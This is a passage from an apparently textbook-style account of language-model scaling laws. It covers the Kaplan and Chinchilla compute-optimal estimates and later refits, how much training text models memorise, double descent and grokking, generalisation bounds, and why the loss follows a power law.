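Repeating this for increasingly large compute budgets C gave N ∝ C^0.73 and D ∝ C^0.27, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. So a developer with ten times the compute should use 5.4 times as many parameters but only 1.9 times as many tokens. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that "big models may be more important than big data".

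*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this looks odd given the separate power laws, in which data has the larger exponent and so seems the better resource to increase. The paper's explanation is that larger models are more sample-efficient, meaning they need fewer tokens to reach a given loss. The algebra also helps explain the result. When two errors add together and each falls as a power law, the best split of a fixed amount of compute keeps them in a fixed proportion. The error that falls more slowly therefore needs the larger increase in its resource, and in Kaplan and colleagues' formula that is the error from limited model size.

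Developers built models this way. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, Gopher 280 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG 530 billion, but each was trained on about 300 billion tokens. Applying the advice to these models meant extrapolating far beyond the evidence, since all three were more than a hundred times as large as the biggest model Kaplan and colleagues had measured.

Kaplan and colleagues knew that the trend could not hold indefinitely. If data grows only as C^0.27, where C is compute, then under the data law the loss can fall no faster than C^(−0.026), because 0.27 × 0.095 is about 0.026. Under the compute law, the loss falls as C^(−0.05), so the predicted loss eventually drops below the minimum possible under the data law. They estimated that this contradiction would arise at around 10^4 petaflop/s-days, or 9 × 10^23 FLOP, and warned that the figure could be ten times higher or lower. Gopher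 and Chinchilla each used about 6 × 10^23 FLOP.

### Three ways to find the best model size

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 transformers with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens, without repeating text. Most had over 500 million parameters, while many of Kaplan and colleagues' models had fewer than 100 million.

Hoffmann and colleagues also changed the schedule for the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually start with a high rate and lower it along a cosine curve, because large steps make fast progress early on but prevent the network from settling at the end. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule, about 131 billion tokens long, for nearly all their runs. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the final loss is lowest if the schedule finishes at about the same time as the run, so they matched the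 schedule's length to each run.

They then estimated the best split in three ways.

**Lowest point on the training curves.** This method uses models from 70 million to 10 billion parameters, each trained four times with schedules whose lengths spanned a factor of 16. Each run gives a curve of loss against compute (C). The method finds the run with the lowest loss at each of 1,500 amounts of compute, then records its model size (N) and the number of tokens it had processed by that point (D). Fitting power laws to these points gave N ∝ C^0.50 and D ∝ C^0.50.

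"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" (Hoffmann et al., 2022) compared models of different sizes at each of nine fixed compute budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP. At a fixed budget C, the model size N determines the number of training tokens, D = C/(6N). As size increased, the final loss fell and then rose, because the smallest models had too few parameters and the largest trained on too little text. Hoffmann et al. fitted a parabola to the losses at each budget to estimate the best size, then fitted power laws across the nine budgets. The best size grew as C^0.49 and the best number of tokens as C^0.51. They repeated the method on a different web corpus and on GitHub code, and again found that size and data should grow at about the same rate.

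**A formula for the loss.** They fitted the three-part formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

to the final losses from both sets of experiments. To find the best split, substitute D = C/6N and look for the N at which the loss stops falling. This happens when

αA/N^α = βB/D^β,

and solving for N gives N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)). The fitted exponents were α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, so size should grow as C^0.46 and data as C^0.54.

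| Estimate | Exponent for model size | Range from resampling the runs |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest point on the training curves | 0.50 | 0.488–0.502 |
| Fixed budgets | 0.49 | 0.462–0.534 |
| Formula | 0.46 | 0.454–0.455 |
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.73 | not given |

If both exponents are 0.5, the best number of tokens per parameter is the same at every scale. The training-curve estimate of this number is about 20. By that estimate, a model the size of GPT-3 should be trained on 3.7 trillion tokens, about twelve times as many as GPT-3 was.

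### Chinchilla and Gopher in the formula

For Gopher's compute budget, the three methods gave a best size of between 40 and 70 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues built Chinchilla at the upper end of that range. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, list the constants of the original fit as E = 1.693, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849. With E and the exponents rounded to two decimal places, the two models come out as follows:

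| | Chinchilla | Gopher |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 billion | 280 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.4 trillion | 300 billion |
| Irreducible loss, E | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Error from limited size, A/N^α | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Error from limited data, B/D^β | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Total loss | 1.94 | 1.99 |

Chinchilla has a lower loss than Gopher because of the data term. Being a quarter of Gopher's size raises its loss by 0.03, but training on more text lowers it by 0.09. Adding parameters to Gopher could have reduced its loss very little, because its size term was only 0.05.

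The gap of 0.06 is 19% of Gopher's reducible loss. This figure isn't very precise, because both totals fall by about 0.02 if the exponents are left unrounded.

Chinchilla and Gopher differed in more than model size and amount of data. Chinchilla used a newer version of the training algorithm, which lowered the loss by itself, and a slightly different tokenizer and mix of text. Hoffmann and colleagues also warned that Chinchilla's training data was more likely to include some of the test passages, because there was four times as much of it. They had only these two comparable runs at that scale.

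Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, partly reconstructed the data behind the formula and fitted it again. They objected to the reported ranges, and the table of exponents shows why. Resampling moved the fixed-budget exponent by 0.07 but the formula's exponent by only 0.001, which is far too precise for a few hundred noisy runs. Their fit changed every constant:

| | Original fit | Refit |
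|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| Exponent for best model size | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Best size for Gopher's budget | 40 billion | 72 billion |
| Tokens per parameter at that size | 59 | 18 |

B and β compensate for each other, so the fivefold change in B has less effect than its size suggests. The last two rows, which are calculated from the constants, matter more. The original formula gives a 40-billion-parameter model trained on 2.4 trillion tokens. The refitted formula gives a model very close to Chinchilla and agrees with the other two methods, so the original constants were probably wrong, and the advice to increase size and data equally still holds. The refit also roughly halves the predicted difference in loss between Chinchilla and Gopher, to 0.03.

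A ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute, but a smaller model takes less compute to run after training. By the refitted formula, a model half the size of Chinchilla would match its loss after training on 3.6 trillion tokens. Training would take 30% more compute than Chinchilla's, but each later use would take about half as much. *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that developers now often train smaller models well beyond 20 tokens per parameter for this reason.

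### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference between the two estimates partly to the learning-rate schedule. Kaplan and colleagues had measured losses partway through long runs, when the learning rate was still high. A run planned to end at that point would have reached a lower loss, so Kaplan and colleagues underestimated what a model can achieve with less data. Hoffmann and colleagues thought this had helped push the earlier estimate towards larger models. They also pointed to the small size of the earlier models.

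Pearce and Song found a simpler cause, which was that parameter counts had left out the embeddings. In the Chinchilla family, a model with N non-embedding parameters has about 47,500 × N^(1/3) embedding parameters. When N is 1 billion, embeddings make up under 5% of the total, so leaving them out hardly matters. They make up half of the total when N is 10 million and more than 80% when N is 1 million.

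Leaving embedding parameters out of the model size N changes the calculated best split of compute between model size and data, even though the networks are the same. In a very small network nearly all the parameters are embeddings, so the total parameter count grows only as N^(1/3). The error from limited size therefore falls as N^(−α/3) instead of N^(−α), and the exponent for the best model size changes from β/(α+β) to β/(α/3+β). With the refitted constants, it rises from 0.51 to 0.76.

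Kaplan and colleagues' models ranged from sizes at which embeddings are a significant share of the parameters to sizes at which they are negligible. Pearce and Song used Hoffmann and colleagues' formula to simulate training curves for 20 model sizes across that range, left out the embeddings, and fitted a power law relating optimal model size to compute. The exponent was 0.74 with the formula's original constants and 0.78 with the refitted ones, close to Kaplan and colleagues' 0.73.

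The simulation applies the formula to models thousands of times smaller than any used to fit it, so Pearce and Song also trained five real models, with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted all the parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. Switching to schedules like Hoffmann and colleagues' had a much smaller effect, and in the wrong direction, raising the exponent from 0.46 to 0.49.

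In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian and colleagues (2024) first recreated Kaplan and colleagues' setup, using the same batch size and schedule and leaving the network's output layer out of the parameter count. This gave an exponent close to 0.88, the value Kaplan and colleagues had measured before adjusting for batch size. Porian and colleagues then corrected one thing at a time until they reached Hoffmann and colleagues' result.

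Porian and colleagues made one correction to the warmup, the opening stretch of training in which the learning rate climbs from zero. In Kaplan and colleagues' runs it lasted 1.57 billion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 10 million parameters should finish training after 200 million tokens, only an eighth of the way through that warmup. This made small models seem to need far more text than they did. Large models were not affected, so the best model size appeared to grow faster with compute than it should have. Porian and colleagues also had to adjust the batch size and learning rate to suit each scale. Like Pearce and Song, they found that learning rate decay was not the main cause of the overestimate.

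The two accounts agree that parameter counting contributed to the error, but disagree about how much the other factors mattered. According to both, the error came from small models and became a serious problem when developers extrapolated from them to models a hundred times larger.

Pearce and Song also compared how fast the loss falls with compute. Kaplan and colleagues' exponent was 0.050 or 0.057, depending on the adjustment for batch size, while the refitted Chinchilla constants give 0.178. The gap again comes partly from small models and missing embeddings, but also from the missing floor. *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes* puts the two laws in a form that allows a direct comparison:

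| Compute (FLOP) | Loss with no floor (Kaplan and colleagues) | Loss with a floor of 1.69 (Hoffmann and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 3.32 | 3.55 |
| 10^21 | 2.35 | 2.34 |
| 10^24 | 1.66 | 1.91 |
| 10^27 | 1.18 | 1.77 |

The corpora and tokenizers were different, so small gaps between the columns mean little, and the shapes of the curves matter more. Around 10^21 FLOP the curves are almost the same and would be hard to distinguish by measurement. With a million times more compute from there, one law predicts that the loss falls by half, and the other predicts a fall of about a quarter.

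### How far to trust the fits

A formula that fits every measured run can still give bad forecasts. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that the best model size in their data grew slightly more slowly at high compute than a power law would predict, and said they might still be overestimating the best size.

Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, criticise the formula itself for adding a size term to a data term. This implies that ten times as much text lowers the loss by the same amount in a small model as in a large one. They got much closer to the measured losses by fitting a separate curve in D for each model size, and a separate curve in model size for each value of D. They also found that leaving out the floor could make an exponent less than half of what it should be.

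They accept the power laws themselves. For curves in D, a power law had 50 to 100 times less squared error than the best exponential curve, and for curves in N it usually had 5 to 100 times less. They suggest training a small neural network to predict the loss from N and D, then using its predictions to find the best split. The network predicts loss between measured runs more accurately than Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, but it is less useful for a run far larger than any in the data, because that still requires choosing a curve and extending it.

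Their experiments used only small transformers, with two layers and a context of 100 tokens, but still reproduced the disagreement between Kaplan and Hoffmann by including or excluding the embeddings. They also found early signs that models use their parameters more efficiently when the initial parameters and learning rates are set differently. If so, the best number of tokens per parameter would depend on the training recipe, and 20 would apply to only one recipe.

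*Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) proposed an earlier alternative, a curve that on logarithmic axes consists of straight sections joined by smooth turns. Its forecasts were often ten times as accurate as those of other formulas, for task performance as well as loss. However, each turn adds constants that must be fitted, and a turn beyond the range of the measured runs can't be detected from them.

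Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, take almost the opposite position to Barkeshli and colleagues. They argue that the exponents hardly vary at all, and that changes in data or design affect only the coefficients, the numbers in the position of A and B. In their version both exponents are one third:

L = L₀ + c_N/N^(1/3) + c_D/D^(1/3).

With equal exponents, the best N and D both grow as C^(1/2), as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, and the reducible loss falls as C^(−1/6). A tenfold increase in compute then cuts the reducible loss by 32%, compared with 30% under the original Chinchilla constants and 34% under the refit.

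The best number of tokens per parameter is (c_D/c_N)³, so a 10% rise in c_D would move it from 20 to about 27. If Liu and Gore are right, a developer who changes the data or the network can keep the old exponents but would need to measure the coefficients again. They also derive the best network shape, which has a width about 64 times the number of layers. Any ratio between 20 and 180 adds less than 5% to the reducible loss, which would explain why Kaplan and colleagues found that shape mattered so little.

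They support this by fitting the fixed-exponent formula to the reconstructed Chinchilla data and to a separate family of models called Farseer. The formula fits both well, though the fit excludes the Chinchilla runs with the least training data. They also point out that the two published values of β, 0.28 and 0.37, are both close to one third. This is weak evidence, because both values come from the same experiments, and if a new analysis can move β by that much, the data aren't precise enough to tell one third from many other numbers.

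Barkeshli and colleagues' measurements are harder to reconcile with fixed exponents. Their exponent for data was about 0.5 on ordinary web text and stayed near 0.5 on simplified artificial text, but the exponent for model size changed steadily as the text became simpler. On random walks through a network of points, which are much simpler than language, the exponents were 0.75 for data and 1.03 for size. Liu and Gore expect their exponents only in large, well-trained models, so two-layer networks may not be a fair test. But nobody has yet shown that large models' exponents stay the same when the data changes.

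All these laws also assume that the composition of the training and test text stays the same as models grow. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) argues that clear laws exist only for held-out loss on a fixed distribution of data. Developers change the mix of web pages, books and code from one model to the next, and each change can shift the loss curve they are extrapolating.

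## Why more data turns memorising into generalising

Scaling laws describe how fast the loss on unseen text falls, but they do not explain why a network that could store its training examples learns anything useful about other text. Image researchers faced this problem first because their networks were large enough to memorise their training data. The problem is different for language models, which have far more training data than they could store.

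### Networks that fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories with 50,000 training images, after replacing every label with a random one. The only thing left to learn was which label went with which picture. A network with 1.65 million parameters reached 100% accuracy on the training images but 9.8% on test images, about the same as guessing. With the true labels, the same network also reached 100% on the training images but scored 86% on test images, even with no data augmentation or weight decay.

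The network, the algorithm and the settings were the same in both cases, so none of these alone can explain the difference between 86% and 9.8%. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) uses the fit to random labels as evidence that large networks can represent more than simple rules. Being limited to simple rules therefore can't be the reason they generalise.

Regularisation does not explain it either. With true labels, random cropping and weight decay together raised test accuracy only from 86% to 89%. On ImageNet, a larger network fitted 95% of a million random labels without regularisation and about 90% with it. Zhang and colleagues concluded that regularisation can help but is neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalisation.

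Memorising was so easy because the network had far more parameters than the labels had bits. Picking one of ten categories takes 3.3 bits, so 50,000 random labels hold about 166,000 bits, or a tenth of a bit per parameter. (Krizhevsky and colleagues counted bits in the same way for AlexNet.) Many settings of the parameters can fit so few bits, and some generalise much better than others. A fully connected network of similar size also fitted the true labels perfectly, but it scored only 52% on the test images.

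### Double descent

As a model grows, its test error can fall, rise and then fall again, a pattern that Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) called double descent in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*. Statistics textbooks describe the first fall and the rise as a U-shaped curve, in which small models miss real patterns and large ones fit noise. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues found that test error peaks at the interpolation threshold, the size at which a model can only just fit its training set exactly. Beyond that size, the error falls again, often below the bottom of the U.

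In one experiment, a simple model was trained on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. Its error on new images peaked when it had 10,000 adjustable features, at which point its predictions were useless. For a small neural network trained on 4,000 images in ten classes, the error peaked at about 40,000 parameters, one for each combination of image and class.

At the threshold there is essentially only one way to fit every example, and it may require extreme parameter values. A larger model can fit the same examples in many ways, including smoother ones. Belkin and colleagues illustrated this by fitting curves to ten points. The overall size of the coefficients was about 695 with 40 features and about 159 with 4,000, and the larger model passed through the same points with a smoother curve. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) points out that linear models show double descent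 too, so it isn't unique to neural networks.

In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) replaced the parameter count with a broader measure, effective model complexity. This is the largest number of examples on which a given training procedure can reach almost zero training error. It depends on training length as well as network size, so test error can rise and fall again during a single long run. Test error peaks when effective model complexity roughly equals the number of training examples.

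More data therefore moves the peak towards larger models, so a model that was past the peak can end up on it. In one translation experiment, increasing the training set from 4,000 to 18,000 examples made some transformers worse. Such cases are unusual. The effect was strongest when some training labels were wrong, and with clean labels the peak often shrank to a plateau.

Language models avoid the double descent peak mainly because they are trained on much more data than they can fit. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that double descent generally does not appear in the scaling studies by Kaplan and colleagues and by Hoffmann and colleagues.

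### Training on each token once

When a training run never repeats text, each batch is a fresh sample from the same source as the test text. On average, the parameter changes that would lower the loss on a fresh batch are the ones that would lower it on all text from that source, so training directly optimises the test loss. This stops being true when a batch is repeated, because the parameters already reflect chance details of that batch, and further changes can fit those details more closely.

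*Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?* (2026) compares the two situations. On CIFAR, the networks reached a training loss between 0.0001 and 0.001 after about 200 passes over the data, and the method with the highest training loss had the lowest test loss. On ImageNet, a larger dataset, the methods ranked in nearly the same order on both losses. In language-model pretraining, lowering the training loss directly lowered the loss on held-out text.

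Xiao (2024), in *Rethinking Conventional Wisdom in Machine Learning*, tracked training and test losses for transformers trained on web text. The two losses stayed close even as model size grew by a factor of 500 and compute by a factor of 250,000.

The argument has two limits. First, web text contains copies, so a passage counted as new may be one the model has already processed. Second, developers record the training loss on each batch before the model learns from it, so a finished model could still predict its training text better than new text, by an amount that depends on how much it can store.

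### Fresh images and reused images

If memorising were the main effect of reusing data, a network trained on fresh examples should do much better than one that sees the same examples repeatedly. Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi tested this in *The Deep Bootstrap Framework* (2020). CIFAR-10 was too small, so they used a generative model to produce 6 million similar images and another network to label them. They trained one copy of a network on 50,000 of these images for 100 epochs and another on 5 million for one epoch. Both took the same number of steps with the same settings.

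They then split the test error into two parts:

test error with reused data = test error with fresh data + extra error from reuse.

The error here is one minus the probability given to the correct label. Reusing images added little error. Across 500 randomly generated convolutional designs, the two copies' errors were often within 3% of each other at the end of training, even though one copy had trained on a hundred times as many different images.

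This gives a different explanation for why more data helps. With a small training set, test error fell nearly as it did with fresh images until the network had fitted almost all its training examples, then stopped improving. A larger training set took longer to fit, so test error kept falling for longer. Data augmentation worked mainly in the same way, which may partly explain why it mattered so much for AlexNet.

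Networks that had fitted their reused images gave extreme probabilities, and their test loss was far higher than that of networks trained on fresh images, even where the error was close. Since researchers judge language models by their loss, the experiment does not show that language models could reuse text with so little harm. Reusing images also added more error when the dataset was small or the images were not augmented.

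### How much a language model can store

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, looked for a way to tell memorised text from text that a model predicts well for general reasons. A model may complete "2^100 =" correctly because it can do arithmetic, even if that line was in its training data. They therefore compare the model with a reference model that stands in for general knowledge of the text. For a passage x, the memorised information in bits is

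log₂ max(p_model(x), p_ref(x)) − log₂ p_ref(x),

where p_model and p_ref are the probabilities that the two models give to the passage. Suppose the reference model could compress a passage to 100 bits and the trained model to 70. The trained model has then memorised 30 bits of it. If the trained model needs 120 bits, it has memorised nothing.

To find the most a model can store, researchers trained models with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters on increasing numbers of random strings, for which general knowledge is useless. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, which is 11 bits per token and 704 bits per string. Each model memorised everything up to a certain amount, after which the total stopped rising. For a model with 6.9 million parameters, the limit was about 25 million bits, the equivalent of 36,000 strings.

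Capacity grew almost in proportion to model size, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter with 32 bits instead of 16 raised average capacity only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter. These figures are lower bounds, because training may not produce the most efficient way to store the strings. They also depend on what the model stores. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares them with an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per parameter for artificial facts. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) found 2.0 to 3.4 bits per parameter for adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters that developers train on top of an existing model.

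At 3.6 bits per parameter, a language model with 1 billion parameters can store 3.6 billion bits. A good model's loss is about 2 nats (natural-log units), or about 3 bits, per token, so if the model is trained on 20 billion tokens, memorising the unpredictable part of them all would take about 60 billion bits. Even using its whole capacity, the model could store only 6% of that.

The same calculation shows how different the image networks were:

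| Network and training data | Capacity at 3.6 bits per parameter | Information to memorise | Data as a multiple of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues' network, 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels | 5.9 million bits | 0.17 million bits | 0.03 |
| AlexNet, 1.2 million ImageNet labels | 216 million bits | 12 million bits | 0.06 |
| 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | 3.6 billion bits | 60 billion bits | 17 |
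| 8 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 29 billion bits | 45 trillion bits | 1,600 |

The last row uses the size and training data of a Llama 3 model from Meta. The first two rows are rough estimates, because nobody measured the 3.6 figure on image networks. The contrast would hold even if the figure were off by several times, because the image networks could store all their labels many times over.

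Capacity also limits how far a finished model's loss on its training text can drop below its loss on new text. At 20 training tokens per parameter, a capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter limits the difference to 0.18 bits per token, or about 0.12 nats. The real difference should be smaller, since the model uses some of its capacity for general patterns.

Morris and colleagues then trained models on real web text after removing duplicates. The test loss rose as the dataset approached a model's capacity, then fell rapidly once the dataset exceeded it. This is double descent again, with the amount of data changing instead of the size of the model. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model without room for each passage has to store information that several passages share, which also helps with new text.

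The measured amount of memorised information also fell, but partly because of the method. The reference model was larger, and a small model trained on a lot of text usually predicts worse than a large one, in which case the measured memorisation is zero. Better evidence comes from membership inference, which means guessing from a model's loss on a passage whether it was in the training data. This became harder as datasets grew. The researchers' formula implies that with 100 or more tokens per parameter, guesses about an average passage would be no better than chance.

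### Passages that models still memorise

Large models can still reproduce some training passages word for word. This is consistent with the capacity argument, because capacity limits how much a model can memorise in total, not how much it memorises of any one passage. At 3 bits per token, a 1,000-token passage takes about 3,000 bits, so the billion-parameter model in the example could store 12,000 such passages in 1% of its capacity.

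Duplicated passages are the most likely to be memorised. If a passage occurs 100 times in the corpus, storing it still takes 3,000 bits of capacity but removes up to 300,000 bits from the total training loss. Morris and colleagues found that they had to remove duplicates carefully to measure how much text they could extract. On large datasets without duplicates, they could extract training passages at almost exactly the same rate as passages the model had never processed, so successful extraction there came from good prediction. However, their sequences were only 64 tokens long, and real training corpora are rarely so free of duplicates, so the result does not show that commercial models have stored no passages.

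Rare facts are a different case, because memorising them can be a form of generalising. A model can't work out a minor politician's birthplace from general patterns, but if it stores the answer from one page, it will better predict other pages that mention it. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate that storing every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would take a model with about a trillion parameters and 100 epochs of training. For facts like these, a bigger model helps partly because it can memorise more.

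### Memorising and generalising at different speeds

Whether a network memorises depends on more than its capacity. Song and Ye studied grokking in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (May 2026). In grokking, a network fits its training examples long before it does well on test examples. Power and colleagues discovered this in 2022 in small transformers learning arithmetic.

Song and Ye's task was division modulo a prime number, where results wrap around as hours do on a clock. Modulo 7, for example, 3 divided by 5 is 2, because 5 × 2 = 10 and 10 leaves a remainder of 3. They trained small transformers on half of all the possible questions for a given prime and tested them on the rest. They measured two times, both in epochs:

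- generalising time, until the model answered 99% of the test questions correctly;
- memorising time, until a model of the same size fitted 99% of an equally large set of random answers.

Small models reached high accuracy on training and test questions together, even when their estimated capacity was well above what memorising the training answers required. Capacity alone therefore did not determine whether a model memorised first. Only larger models memorised first and generalised later, a pattern called grokking. Grokking began near the model size at which memorising became as fast as generalising. Across ten primes, the predicted and observed sizes had a rank correlation of 0.988, although grokking typically began at a size about a third smaller than predicted.

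The memorising time depended mainly on f, the information in the answers divided by the model's capacity:

memorising time ≈ 12 × e^(11.1f) epochs.

Memorising took about 37 epochs when the answers would fill a tenth of the model's capacity, and about 3,100 when they would fill half. More data therefore slows memorising greatly, well before the model runs out of room. Generalising took slightly fewer epochs for larger primes, which have more training questions. With enough data, generalising should always be faster than memorising, and the fitted formulas predicted that no model of any size would grok consistently for primes above about 168. There were a few exceptions just above that number, but none at the largest primes tested, 193 to 199.

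These were two-layer transformers learning an exact rule over many epochs, and their capacity was only about 0.8 bits per parameter. Language has no single rule. But if memorising takes many passes even under these conditions, a model trained on most of its text only once has little chance to memorise it. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) explains that this is hard to check in large models because they make roughly one pass through mixed and partly redundant text.

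### A bound on the gap

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, turned the idea of limited storage into a mathematical guarantee. If a model takes few bits to describe compared with the number of tokens it has fitted, it can't have fitted many accidents of those tokens. To make the description short, they quantise the model, which means rounding its parameters so that each takes only a few bits. They also mix a little random guessing into its predictions, so that no single token can have an unlimited loss. For this altered model, with high probability,

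test loss ≤ training loss + C ln V + √(2C) + Σ√C + Q.

V is the vocabulary size, Σ measures how much the loss varies between tokens, and Q is the loss added by rounding. C is the description length per token, approximately (N/D) × b × ln 2, where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and b the number of bits per parameter. The bound thus has three ingredients: parameters per token, variation in the loss, and rounding error. The researchers give rough values for a typical model with 20 tokens per parameter and 3 bits per parameter:

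| Term | Size in nats per token | As models grow at 20 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| C ln V, cost of a possible random guess | 1.2 | Constant |
| √(2C), cost of mixing in guesses | 0.5 | Constant |
| Σ√C, variation in the loss | 0.03 | Shrinks |
| Q, rounding error | 0.1 | Shrinks |

The total is about 1.8 nats, which is a weak guarantee because it is almost as large as the training loss of about 2. The terms that shrink with scale are small. The two larger terms depend mostly on the number of parameters per token, which stays at 1/20.

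Finzi and colleagues therefore measured how much a model has absorbed in another way. They added up the model's loss on each token during its first pass over the text, then subtracted the finished model's total loss on the same tokens. The difference is an upper bound on the information the parameters have gained from the text. If the loss follows Hoffmann and colleagues' formula with the refitted exponent of 0.37, this bound grows as D^0.63, where D is the number of training tokens. Ten times as much text then raises the bound only about fourfold, so the bound per token falls by 57%. For the Pythia models, a public family with between 70 million and 12 billion parameters, Finzi and colleagues measured an exponent of about 0.5.

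With this measure, the main terms in the bound shrink as models grow, but at the sizes tested it gives a looser bound than rounding does. They expected this measure of a model's information to become the tighter one somewhere between 20 and 30 billion parameters.

### From closing the gap to lowering the loss

Xiao argues that researchers should design models differently because of these changes. With a small dataset, a large network can bring the training loss close to zero, so researchers work on the generalisation gap, mostly through regularisation. With more text than a model can fit, the gap is close to zero, so they have to lower the training loss.

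L2 regularisation, which adds a penalty for large parameters to the loss, affected an image network and a language model differently. In a 50-layer image network trained on ImageNet, it lowered training accuracy from 86% to 81% but raised test accuracy from 70% to 76%. In a language model with 151 million parameters, it only reduced the test loss from 2.980 to 2.975. Weight decay, which shrinks the parameters directly, reduced it to 2.952. The language model had no gap between training and test loss to close, so weight decay must have helped in some other way, as it had in AlexNet.

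Dropout also became unnecessary. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that models pretrained for one epoch without dropout had a lower loss and did better on tests of grammar and question answering than models pretrained with it. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) found that regularisation becomes useful again when developers repeat text.

The change also makes methods harder to compare. Researchers working on CIFAR could train many networks and keep the one that did best on held-out images. A developer may only be able to afford one run at the largest scale, and Xiao found that some methods do better than the alternatives in small runs but worse in large ones. For example, a fixed learning rate worked as well as one lowered in proportion to the network's width, up to a width of 1,024. Beyond that, the fixed rate did increasingly worse.

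Another case combined a different activation function, stronger weight decay and rescaled parameter updates. Together, these changes lowered the loss in small runs but raised it above about 2 to 3 × 10^20 FLOP. Xiao could not explain the reversal. A scaling law fitted to runs of up to 4 × 10^19 FLOP predicted a reversal, but at more than ten times the compute at which it occurred.

### What the gap leaves unexplained

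None of this explains why the loss becomes low. In the Deep Bootstrap experiments, researchers trained a convolutional network and a fully connected one on fresh images, so neither could gain by memorising. The fully connected network could represent everything the convolutional one could, yet the convolutional network's test error fell much faster. Plentiful data prevented both networks from overfitting but did not make them equally good at learning.

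Finzi and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their theory, which derives the slow growth of information in a model from the shape of its loss curve but doesn't explain that shape. Their argument does require the gap between training and test loss to shrink at least as fast as the reducible part of the training loss. Otherwise the gap would eventually make up most of the reducible test loss, which nobody has observed. For models that train on fresh text, the main thing left to explain is why the loss falls as a power law and what sets the exponent.

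## Why the loss falls as a power law

Language models have much smaller data exponents than simple problems such as estimating the bias of a coin. In *Learning Curve Theory*, Hutter (2021) conjectured that small exponents appear only when the data is so complex that no model with a fixed number of parameters could capture all of it. If so, there is always something left to learn, and the theories below differ mainly over what that is.

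### A long tail of patterns

Hutter analysed about the simplest learner that shows the effect. Each example contains one pattern, and the pattern determines the answer. The learner stores every pattern it meets and gets a question right only if it has met that pattern before. If pattern k has probability p_k, the chance of an error after D examples is

Σ p_k (1 − p_k)^D,

because pattern k has to be absent from all D examples and then turn up in the next one.

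Suppose the probabilities have a long tail, with p_k proportional to k^−(1+a) for some positive a. Word frequencies come close to this. By Zipf's law, the second most common word in a text occurs about half as often as the most common one and the third about a third as often, which corresponds to a near zero. The learning curve then follows in four steps:

1. After D examples, pattern k has turned up about D·p_k times. The learner has therefore met most patterns with a probability above 1/D and few of those below it.
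2. The boundary between them is at a rank k* where k*^−(1+a) is proportional to 1/D, so k* grows as D^(1/(1+a)).
3. The chance of an error is roughly the total probability of all patterns beyond k*. Adding up k^−(1+a) from k* onwards gives a sum proportional to k*^−a.
4. Substituting for k*, the error falls as D^(−a/(1+a)).

With a = 0.1, ten times as much data multiplies the number of known patterns by 8.1 but removes only 19% of the remaining error, because the new patterns are rare. Halving the error takes about 2,000 (2^11) times as much data. The exponent is 1/11, or 0.091, close to the 0.095 that Kaplan and colleagues measured for data. But the match is weak evidence, because a can be chosen to give any exponent below 1. The refitted Chinchilla exponent of 0.37 would need a = 0.58.

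The small exponent is better evidence of a long tail than the power law is. Hutter found that the error still follows a power law when the probabilities of the patterns fall off exponentially with rank, but with an exponent of 1. If a limited number of patterns are all equally common, the error falls exponentially.

Hutter also tested the learner on the first 20,469 words of a book, where it had to give each word a fixed label. More than half of the distinct words appeared only once. The error followed a power law fairly well at first, then fell faster as the learner ran out of new words. When the labels are noisy, the loss also has a floor and a term that shrinks as 1/D, but the long-tail term is unchanged.

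This learner can't apply what it learns about one pattern to another, and it has no model size to vary. Hutter calls it totally unrealistic as a model of deep learning, but thinks it captures a true reason for the scaling with data.

### Skills instead of patterns

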